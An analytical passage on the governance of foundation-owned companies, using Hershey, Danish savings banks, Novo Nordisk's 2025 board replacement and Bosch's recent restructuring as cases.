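### Protected from managers, or successors to the founder

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013), an earlier version of the study, called the feature it measured "managerial distance". The simplest explanation for the results is that distance protects a board from capture by the company's managers. Managers who see the directors every week can lobby for their own projects and choose what the directors hear. A board will also be slow to admit that an expansion it helped to plan has failed.

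Evidence from companies with ordinary owners gives this some support. Hansmann and Thomsen cite a study of multinational groups by Wendy Carlin, Andrew Charlton and Colin Mayer, in which subsidiaries earned more on their investments when they were further from the parent company and when outsiders held more of their shares.

The other explanation is that a director may come to see himself as the founder's successor and act as a "virtual owner", although he has no claim on the profits. With a separate office, a separate board and a company to supervise, he is in much the same position as the founder who owned it. Hansmann and Thomsen noticed that directors often described their role in terms of what the founder had set out in the charter.

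They prefer this second explanation for why foundation-owned companies do well in general. Keeping managers at a distance removes an obstacle to good supervision, but it doesn't give directors a reason to put in the effort, as a sense of being the founder's heir might.

The data cannot separate the effect of directors' distance from managers from that of their attachment to the founder, because almost every component fits both explanations. A separate office keeps directors away from managers' lobbying and reminds them that they are there as owners. Board separation does the same. Hansmann and Thomsen had no measure of directors' beliefs or the founder's fame, so they could not compare boards that were equally distant from managers but differed in their attachment to the founder.

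They also found that companies had an ROA about 2.5 points higher when someone with the founder's surname sat on the foundation's board. This fits the idea of succession better than the idea of distance, although relatives may also know the business well or have money at stake. Foundation directors are 99 per cent Danish and serve for almost ten years on average, compared with less than seven on the boards of investor-owned listed companies. Such a group could easily share a strong sense of duty to the founder, but it could just as easily become insular and complacent.

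A good test would be to find foundations that have no founder to succeed. Denmark created some in 1988.

### Savings banks that became foundations

That year, a new law let Danish savings associations, which had been cooperatives, become listed companies. An association converted by donating its assets to a foundation, which set up a bank as a limited company, sold a minority of the shares to investors and kept control. No entrepreneur had built these banks or written a charter to preserve them, and according to Hansmann and Thomsen they had a long record of mediocre results.

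Seventeen associations converted, and only six of the banks survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis because they had taken excessive risks. The failures became a public scandal, and critics partly blamed foundation directors who had not supervised the banks properly.

Hansmann and Thomsen see this as support for their view that directors need a founder to identify with. But the law also required each bank's board to choose more than half of its foundation's directors from among its own members, so the people running the bank picked most of the people who were supposed to supervise it. Under this rule, nearly all these foundations would have failed the index's test of board separation, so their record fits the capture explanation just as well.

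The Norwegian savings banks described earlier make the lack of a founder seem less important. They had no celebrated founders either, yet they did better than commercial banks. Outsiders had a say in who chose their boards, and an outside vote seems able to provide at least some of the benefit that Hansmann and Thomsen attribute to loyalty to a founder.

Hansmann and Thomsen do not report how many similar Danish banks survived over the same two decades, so we cannot tell how much worse than normal a survival rate of six out of seventeen is. Banks disappear through mergers as well as failures, and many investor-owned banks failed in 2008. The seventeen banks are better evidence for the narrower claim that foundation ownership does not make a company cautious if the foundation's board depends on the managers it is meant to control.

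These banks were also listed on the stock market, but having minority shareholders and a share price did not prevent their failures. A bank that lends recklessly can report high profits for years before the losses appear, so investors may reward the lending that later causes it to fail.

### The sale that Hershey's trustees abandoned

Unlike the savings banks, the Hershey trust had a famous founder, Milton Hershey, who built the chocolate company, the town around it and the boarding school that the trust supports. By 2002 the trust was worth $5.8 billion, with 57 per cent of it in the company's shares. The collapse of technology stocks and the Enron scandal had made the trustees nervous about relying so heavily on one business. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, which supervises the state's charitable trusts, had reportedly also urged them to diversify.

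On 25 July 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake in Hershey. The company's shares rose that day from $62.50 to $78.30. But residents of the town held rallies and put up signs against the sale, former trustees spoke out, and both candidates for governor opposed it. One of the candidates, Attorney General Mike Fisher, argued in court that a sale would lead to layoffs and factory closures, and won a temporary injunction. In September the trustees dropped the plan, and the shares fell to $65.

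Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to estimate how much of these price changes was due to the news. They predicted how the shares would have moved without the news and treated the rest of the movement as the market's reaction. They found that the announcement raised Hershey's value by more than 25 per cent and the cancellation lowered it by almost 12 per cent. The second figure is smaller partly because the price had already slipped to $72.37 by 5 August as opposition grew.

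In dollars, Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. They put the trust's own loss at about $850 million, close to what its 32 per cent stake would imply:

0.32 × $2.7 billion ≈ $860 million

That is about $67,000 for every resident of the town the attorney general wanted to protect. Klick and Sitkoff argue that effective trustees would already have used their votes to make the company more valuable, so news of a sale should not have raised the price of the other shares so much.

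Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this is one incident at one company. They note that Klick and Sitkoff's charts show Hershey's shares doing much better than its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the announcement. Citing a 2012 *Financial Times* column, they add that the shares had outperformed both for at least 35 years.

On this point, the reply does not really rebut the argument, because it addresses a different question. Hershey could have been a better investment than most companies and still have been worth a quarter more to a buyer. Long-run share returns are also a poor test, because they can be normal even when investors expect waste.

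The jump in price does not show that Hershey was badly run. Buyers usually pay extra for control, even of a well-run company, because they expect to save costs by combining it with their own. Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge that investors may have expected such savings, or even a buyer who would overpay. They say the reason does not matter, because the trustees were passing up money either way. That is true for the school, but the reason matters a great deal for the claim that society lost $2.7 billion, since an overpayment only moves money from the buyer's shareholders to Hershey's.

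Klick and Sitkoff's history of Hershey is better evidence of poor control, because it shows the company sacrificing growth to protect its owner. Milton Hershey's immediate successor worried so much about the school's income that he rationed chocolate during the boom after the Second World War. He built silos for a huge reserve of cocoa beans when he could have built factories. Klick and Sitkoff partly blame these decisions for Hershey's weak position abroad compared with Mars, Nestlé and Cadbury.

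The trust's finances look more like drift than anything in the company's accounts, because the trust had accumulated far more money than its work seemed to require. By 2005 it had grown to $8.8 billion, more than $5 million for each of the roughly 1,700 pupils that Klick and Sitkoff report. According to a biography of Milton Hershey that they cite, the school had no more children at the start of 2005 than in 1963.

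Yet in 2002, the trustees themselves tried to give up the trust's control of the company for the sake of the school's finances, and an elected official stopped them. Agency theory alone doesn't explain this, because it predicts that a self-appointing board would be the least likely to propose giving up control.

### Founder, charter, competition and regulation

A respected founder may help a board take its duties seriously, but he cannot settle a dispute about what those duties are. *Milton Hershey's Trust*, an essay from the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, notes that Hershey had considered selling the company more than once and had meant his fortune mainly for the children. Opponents of a sale also appealed to his vision, which they believed included the town.

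His deed of trust only partly settled the question. It gave the trustees full authority over investments and did not require them to keep the shares. It did not make the town a beneficiary, but the attorney general argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts". The Philanthropy Roundtable essay calls the attorney general's and the courts' handling of the case outrageous, although it accepts that a trustee could reasonably have supported or opposed the sale.

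A charter like the Novo Nordisk Foundation's, which tells the board to keep control, would have left less room for this argument, but it would also have prevented the trustees from spreading the school's risk. Founders have to choose between protecting the company from a careless board and giving a good board freedom to act. They also need to plan for the fund outgrowing its purpose, as Hershey's did because its purpose was so narrow. The usual remedy is for a court to widen the purpose, which newer American trust rules allow when a fund has become wastefully large.

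Competition helps foundations govern well if a company's mistakes hurt it soon enough. Hansmann and Thomsen note that Danish foundation-owned companies sell more abroad than other Danish companies, so most cannot rely on a sheltered home market. Hershey's popularity with American customers let it survive years of excessive caution. In banking, competition can even encourage excessive risk, because a riskier bank can offer better terms than its rivals until its loans go bad.

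Denmark's small business community may also put some pressure on directors, since those who ruin a well-known company will keep meeting people who know about it. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that this explains much. The savings banks belonged to the same community, and profits vary widely even among the industrial companies.

Regulation had the least reassuring record in these two cases. Pennsylvania's attorney general used the power to intervene on behalf of people the trust was not set up to serve. Klick and Sitkoff argue that elected attorneys general normally gain little from watching charities, so they tend to act when an election gives them a reason. Denmark's foundation authority faces less of this temptation, partly because it cannot overrule business decisions. But Danish law itself had required the close ties between the savings banks and their foundations.

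Parliament reversed that rule in 2011, after the bank failures and early results from Hansmann and Thomsen's research, which it had seen. Bank directors may no longer make up a majority of the foundation's board. A government committee then examined the same problem in other industrial foundations, and its 2012 report led to a rule that boards must avoid a majority overlap with the company or explain why they have one. Hansmann and Thomsen expect this to make their study harder to repeat, because it relied on accidental differences in structure that foundations no longer provide when they choose their structure on expert advice.

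## Novo Nordisk's rise, decline and replaced board

In May 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation pushed out the chief executive of the company it controls, and five months later it forced out most of the company's board. The foundation faced no takeover bid, and its directors stood to gain no money from a recovery. Agency theory gives little reason to expect directors in that position to act, so the case is a useful test of whether an ownerless controller will correct a company in decline.

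### From insulin to Wegovy

Novo Nordisk dates back to 1922, when the Danish Nobel laureate August Krogh obtained the rights to produce insulin in Scandinavia, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The company's obesity drugs grew out of its work on diabetes and imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite. After two earlier drugs of this kind, Victoza and Saxenda, it developed semaglutide, which it sells as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for obesity. American regulators approved Wegovy in June 2021. By late 2023 Novo Nordisk was Europe's most valuable company, according to Monocle's *Novo Nordisk’s slimming down is symptomatic of Danish business naivety*, and its share price peaked the following year.

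Foundation ownership may make long investment easier, since a controller that never sells can wait decades for a drug, but companies can also manage it without a foundation. Eli Lilly, the American company that overtook Novo Nordisk, has also sold insulin since the 1920s and developed similar drugs with no foundation in control.

### Falling behind while profits grew

Lilly sells its rival drug, tirzepatide, as Mounjaro for diabetes and Zepbound for obesity. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that in a direct comparison, patients taking tirzepatide lost 47 per cent more weight, in relative terms, than patients taking semaglutide. If the semaglutide group lost 10 per cent of its body weight, for example, the tirzepatide group would lose almost 15 per cent. Novo Nordisk also struggled to make enough Wegovy, and American suppliers filled the gap with cheap copies. In December 2024 Novo Nordisk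 published disappointing trial results for CagriSema, its intended successor to Wegovy. Lilly's sales grew by 32 per cent that year and Novo Nordisk's by 26 per cent.

Investors reacted much more strongly than one might expect from those sales figures. The shares lost half their value between mid-2024 and May 2025 (The Express Tribune, *Novo Nordisk CEO steps down amid obesity drug market setbacks*, 2025). On 21 October 2025 they stood 56 per cent below their price a year earlier (Hipwell and Parker, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*, 2025). In February 2026 the company's market value fell to its lowest level since before Wegovy was approved (BioSpace).

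The accounts looked far healthier. Nathan, in *Novo Nordisk (Q3 results)*, reports that sales rose 15 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, excluding currency movements, and Wegovy sales 54 per cent. Operating profit grew 10 per cent to 95.9 billion kroner, even after about 9 billion of restructuring charges. A complacent board could have pointed to these figures and waited. An outside researcher looking at return on assets would have seen no warning either, because the trouble was in the company's likely future earnings.

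The Danish study of executive departures found that more executives left foundation-owned companies after a loss, but Novo Nordisk was still very profitable when its chief executive left. The foundation therefore acted early judged by the company's accounts, but late judged by its share price, which had already fallen by half.

### How the foundation intervened

The leaders of the foundation's board first approached their counterparts at the company in private. They wanted to discuss replacing the chief executive sooner than planned, and they wanted more seats for the foundation on the company's board. On 16 May 2025 the company announced that the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down. Novo Nordisk (2025) described this as a mutual agreement, but listed the foundation's wish among the reasons, along with the share price and recent trouble in the market.

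Jørgensen had been chief executive since January 2017, and sales, profits and the share price had almost tripled since then, even after the fall. The company's chair, Helge Lund, said the strategy would not change and the board was confident in it. But the foundation's chair, Sørensen, said in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* that the time was right for "a new profile as CEO". Sørensen had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and had chaired the foundation since 2018. He joined the company's board as an observer, and the foundation planned to have him elected as a full member in 2026.

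Maziar Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive in August. In September he announced about 9,000 job cuts, more than a tenth of the workforce, including 5,000 in Denmark. Schmidt and Frovst (2026) report in *Flere end ventet forsvandt i Novo Nordisks store fyringsrunde* that the company had completed the cuts by August 2026 and that the reduction in Denmark was far larger than originally planned.

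The two boards then disagreed about who should oversee the recovery. According to Novo Nordisk (2025), the company's board wanted to add a few directors with particular skills and keep the rest for continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. Given the foundation's majority of the votes, Lund's board gave way and called a special shareholders' meeting. The board had eight members elected by shareholders and four elected by employees. Seven of the eight left, including Lund. The one who stayed was Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, the foundation's investment company.

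Sørensen told analysts that the old board had perhaps been too slow to see how much the American market had changed. He said the disagreement was about "speed and scope". He also accused the board of failing to stop the company from expanding too far as its growth slowed. The company's figures give this some support, since its workforce grew from about 77,400 in May 2025 to about 78,400 in August, after it had announced Jørgensen's departure. Jensen's theory of free cash flow also predicts overexpansion.

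The special meeting on 14 November elected Sørensen as chair and Cees de Jong as vice chair, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels, a former finance chief of Danske Bank, also joined the board. Mikael Dolsten, a former chief scientist at Pfizer, had been on the foundation's original list but did not stand. The foundation chose not to nominate a replacement, Novo Nordisk reported, and left the new board to find two more candidates for the annual meeting in March.

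The board was therefore replaced before it gained the expertise that was supposed to justify the change. It was only in February 2026 that the company nominated Jan van de Winkel, who runs the Danish biotechnology company Genmab, and Ramona Sequeira, who had worked at Takeda and earlier at Lilly. Insider.gr called the nominations a test of Sørensen's promise to give the board more pharmaceutical and commercial experience.

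The order of events also limits the credit the new board deserves. The old board appointed Doustdar, and he announced the job cuts while it was still in office and Sørensen was only an observer. The foundation and the old board agreed that the board needed new members. Without the foundation, the board would probably have been renewed more slowly than it was in October, and the company might not have decided in May to change its chief executive.

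### A large loss that barely touched the grants

The foundation's wealth fell sharply during the crisis. Total assets at Novo Holdings dropped from DKK 1,060 billion in 2024 to DKK 694 billion in 2025, a fall of 34 per cent, and Novo Holdings (2026) attributes most of it to Novo Nordisk's share price. The portfolio of other investments grew from DKK 216 billion to DKK 226 billion. The lost DKK 366 billion would have paid for about 31 years of grants and philanthropic investments at the 2025 level of DKK 11.8 billion:

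366 ÷ 11.8 ≈ 31

Much of this money was never available to spend. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter rules out selling the A shares in Novo Nordisk, which the foundation's investment company values at the market price of the B shares. As long as the foundation keeps control, it can spend only what the shares yield.

Novo Holdings still received DKK 15 billion in dividends in 2025 from Novo Nordisk and Novonesis, an enzyme maker the foundation also controls. These dividends alone exceeded the foundation's grants and philanthropic investments for the year, which were a record. The foundation was under no immediate pressure to cancel a research programme, and its directors lost no money of their own. A family with its fortune in the shares would have felt the fall in their price much more, and might have acted sooner. The foundation did act, though, which suggests that its board was watching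 the company's long-term value, or at least its standing.

Novo Nordisk also suspended its programme of buying back its own shares in 2025. Novo Holdings normally sells some of the shares it is free to sell into these buybacks, so the suspension reduced the foundation's income. Novo Nordisk was in no position to hoard cash, although suspending a buyback might suggest hoarding at another company. Its free cash flow, in the accounting sense of cash from operations minus investment, was 63.9 billion kroner in the first nine months of 2025, 11 per cent less than a year earlier because it invested more. It returned 51.8 billion of that, about 81 per cent, through dividends and buybacks, and it had net debt of 68.6 billion.

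The job cuts are harder to reconcile with a company run for its insiders. More than half of the planned cuts were in Denmark, where the foundation's directors live among the people affected. Employees also elect members to both boards. A controller that mainly wanted to avoid conflict would have resisted cuts on this scale. Sørensen called the situation "a huge failure" and, according to BioPharma Dive, said that many people in the company, its management and its board would have to ask what they could have done differently.

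He did not mention the foundation, although its votes had put the old board in place. Kutay had also sat on that board as the foundation's representative, and Sørensen had chaired the foundation during both the boom and the decline. If the directors were too slow to see the company's problem, the foundation was at least as slow to see that they were the wrong directors. In their letter in the foundation's annual report for 2025, Sørensen and his vice chair thank the companies' boards but do not mention the dispute.

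### One chair for two boards

The sharpest objections concerned Sørensen's election. Lukas Leu, a portfolio manager at the shareholder ATG Healthcare, told BNN Bloomberg (2025) that he did not see why the former chief executive had to be the new chair. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the company's third-largest shareholder, said before the November meeting that it would abstain from voting on the chair and the other nominees. It gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). The pension fund for California's teachers planned to vote against the changes, according to Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025).

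The Norwegian fund abstained again in March 2026, when Sørensen stood for re-election, this time citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). Under its voting guidelines, boards should be independent to avoid conflicts of interest.

None of these votes could have changed the result. In June 2025 the fund held 1.79 per cent of Novo Nordisk, a stake worth $5.54 billion. Because of the A shares' tenfold votes, this stake gave the fund less than 0.6 per cent of the total:

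1.79 ÷ (24.07 × 10 + 75.93) ≈ 0.57%

If every other shareholder had opposed Sørensen, the foundation would still have won by more than three to one. Abstaining at such a company is a way to complain publicly, and its effect depends on whether the foundation cares about its reputation among investors.

The foundation defended its choice mainly by arguing that the market was moving too fast to wait for the annual meeting in March (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). It also argued that Doustdar needed a board with new skills to support him. It intends Sørensen to serve for only two to three years. His tasks in that time are to help the new management restore growth and to find a chair who can lead the company into the 2030s.

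There is a reasonable case for letting Sørensen temporarily chair both the company and the foundation that controls it. He knows the business better than almost any outsider could, and holding both posts means he can end the kind of stalemate that held up decisions in October. But only the foundation can enforce the time limit. If the recovery fails, its board, which he chairs, must decide whether to remove him as the company's chair, and he has had years to influence who sits on it.

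Sørensen gave up the chair of Novo Holdings. According to Novo Holdings, his successor, Lars Green, joined Novo Nordisk in 1992, spent most of his career in the group and sits on the foundation's board. Green is also a director of two other Danish drug companies, LEO Pharma and H. Lundbeck. In November 2026 the Lundbeck Foundation, which owns a large stake in H. Lundbeck, chose Novo Nordisk's departing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, as its next chief executive, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026).

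A small circle of people who have worked together for decades may know the industry well and still share the same blind spots. A former Novo Nordisk executive quoted in Monocle described the company as reluctant to look for leaders outside a small group of Danes. This is one unnamed person's opinion, in an article written after the shares had collapsed. It is consistent with Sørensen's charge that the board misread the American market, though his own election did little to widen the circle.

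Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, reported in June that Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, would never do what Sørensen did. She said the affair had confirmed that her foundation should take the opposite approach. In her view, a foundation should understand its company's market, have advisers ready for a crisis and tell the company about any "red lines". The company's board would stay in charge unless it crossed one.

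Schultz's approach keeps the foundation at a distance, so it can judge the company's board without judging itself. Its weakness is that the foundation might have waited too long for a clear breach, because Novo Nordisk remained profitable and did nothing to threaten the foundation's control. Replacing the board and choosing an outsider to lead the new one would have been consistent with both Schultz's complaint and the Norwegian fund's. It would have brought most of the benefits of acting quickly without making Sørensen answerable to himself.

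Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told Kongskov that the affair could damage international investors' view of Danish foundations that own listed companies. If it does, Jensen and Meckling's model implies that these companies will raise less money when they sell new shares.

### The recovery so far, and Lilly's

The new leadership has been more aggressive. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk tried to outbid Pfizer for Metsera, an obesity drug developer, with an unsolicited offer. It also launched a pill version of Wegovy, and 100,000 Americans were taking it within weeks.

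Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 79.2 billion kroner, 4 per cent higher than a year before at constant exchange rates, with obesity drug sales up 22 per cent. RTTNews' *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026) reports a 27 per cent increase in adjusted operating profit, but the 2025 quarter included 9 billion kroner of transformation costs. Excluding those costs, profit on this measure fell by roughly 7 per cent. Net profit fell by 16 per cent, partly because the company wrote down the value of an experimental drug and some of its manufacturing network.

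The outlook has nevertheless improved. Early in 2026 the company expected sales to fall that year, by 5 per cent according to BioSpace. By the third quarter its forecast ranged from a 2 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise.

Lilly has meanwhile pulled further ahead. It expects revenue of $91 billion to $92 billion in 2026, after about $65 billion in 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026). Pills are one of the few areas where Novo Nordisk compares well, because Lilly's competing pill, Foundayo, sold less than analysts had expected. Among older Americans, however, Lilly seems dominant. TradingPedia's *Lilly Lifts Sales Outlook on GLP-1 Demand, Trims EPS* (2026) cites an estimate by Bernstein analysts that Lilly had won about 70 per cent of the 700,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who had recently started a GLP-1 drug. These patients are a narrow slice of the market,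 so the estimate is weak evidence about sales elsewhere.

| Measure | Novo Nordisk | Eli Lilly |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth, 2024 | 26% | 32% |
| Sales growth, third quarter of 2026 | 4% | 39% |
| Sales, third quarter of 2026 | about $11.8 billion | $24.4 billion |
| Market value, autumn 2026 | about $180 billion | $1.2 trillion |

Novo Nordisk's dollar figures are converted at about 6.7 kroner to the dollar. Its market value is estimated by multiplying its share price by the number of shares implied by its earnings per share.

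Lilly's largest shareholders also include a foundation, the Lilly Endowment, which members of the Lilly family set up in 1937. The Endowment does not control the company, and the American law of 1969 would stop it from acquiring a majority. To dismiss Lilly's board, it would need to persuade other shareholders.

Ownership cannot explain on its own why Lilly overtook Novo Nordisk, because neither company's type of ownership changed between Novo Nordisk's lead and its decline. Lilly's success is therefore not enough to show that foundation control is the weaker arrangement. Lilly's better molecule and Novo Nordisk's production problems each explain a good deal of the reversal. Ownership might explain why Novo Nordisk responded slowly, but a comparison with Lilly cannot test this, because Lilly has not had to recover from a similar fall in these years.

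Lilly also concentrates power. Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026) names David Ricks as both chair and chief executive, whereas Doustdar reports to a chair who can dismiss him. More importantly, Lilly's shareholders could in principle combine to remove Ricks, but no combination of Novo Nordisk's other shareholders could remove Sørensen.

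### What one case can show

The intervention disproves the strongest version of the pessimistic theory, in which directors with no stake and no fear of removal leave a declining company alone. Novo Nordisk's directors showed the kind of firmness the optimistic theory predicted when they dismissed a successful chief executive while profits were still rising and supported a plan that cut thousands of jobs.

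We can't tell from Novo Nordisk's case how often foundations behave this way. Novo Nordisk is one of the most closely watched companies in Europe, and its share price gave the foundation a daily, public measure of what investors thought. Both the company and the foundation cited the falling price when they explained the change of chief executive. A foundation that owns a small, unlisted company gets no such warning, and if it lets the company decline, there may be no dispute to report.

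The results so far also cannot show whether the foundation chose well. New medicines take so long to develop that the company's sales over the next few years will depend heavily on decisions made before 2025. CagriSema, which Novo Nordisk hopes to launch in the United States in early 2027, dates from Jørgensen's time, and one study has already found it less effective than tirzepatide.

Sørensen's departure will be a clearer test. Under the foundation's timetable, he should hand over to a new chair between late 2027 and late 2028. If he stays well beyond that while the company continues to decline, the foundation will have protected one of its own after replacing Lund and Jørgensen.

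## Bosch and other foundation-owned car suppliers in the downturn

Novo Nordisk's foundation could see the company's decline in its falling share price. Bosch has no share price, and it has declined more slowly. European car production has fallen over the past few years, demand for electric cars has been lower than suppliers expected, and Chinese competitors have pushed prices down. This slump hit the large German suppliers at about the same time, so we can roughly compare how they fared under different types of owner. Foundations own Bosch, ZF and Mahle. The Schaeffler family controls Schaeffler and is also the largest shareholder in Continental, the usual example of an investor-owned supplier.

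### A bigger dividend in a loss-making year

Bosch's sales have barely changed since 2023, but its profits have disappeared. The table combines Bosch's figures for 2025 with those in its *Geschäftsbericht 2024*. Figures for dividends to its charitable foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, come from the foundation's *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht 31. Dezember 2025*. Each dividend is listed under the year it relates to, although Bosch pays it the year after.

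| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | €91.6bn | €90.3bn | €91.0bn |
| Operating profit as a share of sales | 5.3% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Research and development | €7.3bn | €7.8bn | €7.9bn |
| Spending on plant and equipment | €5.5bn | €5.1bn | €4.1bn |
| Profit after tax | €2,640m | €1,332m | about –€400m |
| Total dividend | €170m | €186m | €289m |
| Dividend to the Stiftung | €151.8m | €166.1m | €258.0m |
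| Stiftung's dividend as a share of profit | 5.8% | 12.5% | none (loss) |

Bosch's loss makes 2025 look worse than it was because it includes large restructuring costs. *Developing forward* (Hartung and Forschner, 2026), a speech by Bosch's chief executive and finance chief, puts these costs at €2.7 billion, most of which the company had set aside but not yet spent. Without them, profit before tax would have been about €3.2 billion instead of €0.5 billion.

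Over the three years together, the Stiftung's dividends came to about 16 per cent of Bosch's profit:

(151.8 + 166.1 + 258.0) ÷ (2,640 + 1,332 – 400) ≈ 16%

That is well above the roughly 3 per cent that Draheim and Franke reported for Bosch, but mainly because profits collapsed. The share reaching charity is slightly higher still, because Bosch describes the family company that holds another 5 per cent of the capital as a non-profit. The €289 million dividend is still only 0.6 per cent of Bosch's €48.4 billion in equity.

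Bosch raised its dividend by more than half in 2025, when the downturn would have given a board that wanted to hoard profits a good excuse to cut it. The Stiftung's accounts suggest that it needed the money for its hospital in Stuttgart, which it is modernising. It approved €91.1 million for the hospital in 2025 and planned another €166.4 million for building work there in 2026. Although the Stiftung has no votes, it also planned for a much larger dividend that year "in close consultation" with Bosch's management (translated from the German). The dividend therefore seems to follow the charity's needs more than the company's earnings.

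The Stiftung does not appear to be accumulating money either. It approved grants of €194.4 million in 2025, down from €218.3 million but still more than the €166.1 million it received from Bosch that year. It covered much of the gap with €51.4 million of income from its securities fund. Its free reserve of €130 million would pay for about eight months of grants. It also depends heavily on the company it owns in other ways. It rents its offices from Bosch and keeps its spare cash, €38 million at the end of 2025, in an account with Bosch instead of a bank.

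Supporters of foundation ownership say that low payouts protect research in bad years. Low payouts help more through the profits a company retains in good years, which it can draw on or borrow against later, than through the money it saves in a bad year. Bosch kept research spending at 8.7 per cent of sales in 2025. If it had paid out 40 per cent of its profit for 2024, the average Draheim and Franke gave for Germany's largest listed companies, the extra cost would have been about €350 million, or less than 5 per cent of that year's research budget.

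Bosch's research spending has held up better than its research workforce. The company employed 4,706 fewer people in research and development at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 5.4 per cent, while its total workforce fell by 1.2 per cent. In Germany, research staff fell by 7.6 per cent. Spending on plant and equipment fell by about a fifth, though it still exceeded depreciation.

### Who holds the votes

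The trust company holds only 0.01 per cent of Bosch's capital but acts as the owner. Its votes decide the dividend and who represents the shareholders on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers.

The trust company shares several members with the company it controls. According to Bosch, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer is both the trust company's managing partner and chairman of the supervisory board. Bosch also reports that Peter Spuhler, a Swiss industrialist, joined both bodies at the same time, and that two other members left both at the same time. The chief executive has also belonged to the trust company. Industriemagazin's *Bosch gegen sich selbst* reports that Stefan Hartung gave up his place there when he resigned as chief executive in 2026, and that his successor, Christian Fischer, had been a member since 2022.

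Bosch's chief executive therefore helps to run the body that votes on his company's affairs. Hansmann and Thomsen found that one or two shared members may even help, but when the chief executive is one of them, the other partners have to discuss a colleague's performance and rely on him for some of what they know about the company.

The trust company seems stricter about conflicts with outside businesses, such as the one that led Gerd Chrzanowski to leave. Members must also retire at a set age.

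Bosch announces new partners without explaining who chose them. The existing partners presumably fill vacancies themselves. They recruit from a small circle. For example, when Bosch announced changes at the trust company and on the supervisory board, it introduced Martina Merz, a former head of the steelmaker Thyssenkrupp who is also a trustee of the foundation behind Carl Zeiss.

Employees elect half of the supervisory board. Their representatives can question managers, see plans early and delay an appointment. They cannot block the shareholder representatives when those are united, because the chairman has a second vote in a tie, and at Bosch the chairman comes from the trust company. Employees have more power outside the boardroom. A works council, which staff elect to represent them at their workplace, can insist on negotiating the terms of large job cuts, and a union can organise protests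 during the talks.

Hartung's departure shows how little outsiders can learn about this system. He had led the company since 2022, profits had fallen well short of his target, and ntv's *Bosch-Chef Hartung tritt überraschend zurück* (2026) presented his June resignation as a surprise. The trust company may have pushed him out, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did with Jørgensen, or he may have chosen to leave. Bosch had no outside shareholders to whom it had to explain the change, as Novo Nordisk did, so its case is weak evidence that ownerless boards replace managers who fail.

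### Job cuts and the union's objections

Bosch plans to cut about 22,000 jobs in its German car-parts business. It announced the largest batch, 13,000, in September 2025. By February 2026 it had cut about 6,000 of the 22,000, according to dpa-AFX's *Bosch baut bisher 6.000 Stellen in Deutschland ab* (2026). Across all its divisions, it plans to cut some 25,000 jobs in Germany, or 19 per cent of its German workforce at the end of 2024. In September 2026 it announced a further 900 job cuts, half of the jobs at its Nuremberg site.

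Bosch says its car-parts business spends €2.5 billion a year too much to compete. Hartung and Forschner argued that China now sets the price of car parts everywhere, and that new orders will be profitable only if Bosch can fill them cheaply enough. They also said that further delay would have cost more than the agreements with staff. That is plausible, since one year of the cost gap is nearly as large as the whole €2.7 billion restructuring charge.

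The union IG Metall and the works council protested strongly, then went through the affected sites and jobs one by one with Bosch. Infostart's *Leépít a nálunk is jelen lévő autóipari beszállító* (2026) reports that the resulting agreements set deadlines between 2029 and 2032, depending on the site. Bosch relies on voluntary schemes such as severance pay and early retirement, and paid departing staff almost €900 million in 2025. Compulsory dismissals remain possible as a last resort if too few people leave voluntarily.

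Employees have won some concessions. In 2024 they got planned job cuts at two Stuttgart sites reduced from 1,250 to 950. An agreement also ruled out compulsory dismissals at the German car-parts sites until the end of 2027, or 2029 at those two. Some of the 2026 agreements also promise investment and protect training departments. In Nuremberg, IG Metall fears that losing half the jobs will endanger the whole site, according to inFranken's *"Armutszeugnis": Bosch-Kahlschlag in Nürnberg sorgt für Wut und Enttäuschung*.

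These cuts are hard to reconcile with the idea that Bosch is run for its employees, but the company may still have cut too late. It announced modest cuts, softened them, promised job security and then announced 13,000 more. This fits Jensen's expectation that companies without pressure from investors would shrink only when a crisis forced them to. German labour law and forecasts of electric-car sales that nearly everyone in the industry got wrong could also explain the sequence.

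Fischer's own remarks give the criticism some support. In November 2026 he said that Bosch must break the "fetters" it had put on itself over the years, and complained that long internal consultations slowed it down while the market changed, according to dpa-AFX's *Worauf der Bosch-Chef bei der neuen Konzernstruktur setzt*. New chief executives often find fault with what they inherit. Still, growing more absorbed in its own procedures is one of the more common ways an organisation drifts, and it can happen without anyone being greedy.

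### Eight billion euros for heating and air conditioning

While cutting jobs in its main business, Bosch made the largest purchase in its history, paying about €8 billion for the heating, ventilation and air-conditioning business of Johnson Controls and Hitachi. Industriemagazin's *Bosch erfindet sich neu* reports that Bosch issued €5 billion of bonds to help pay for it, also a company record.

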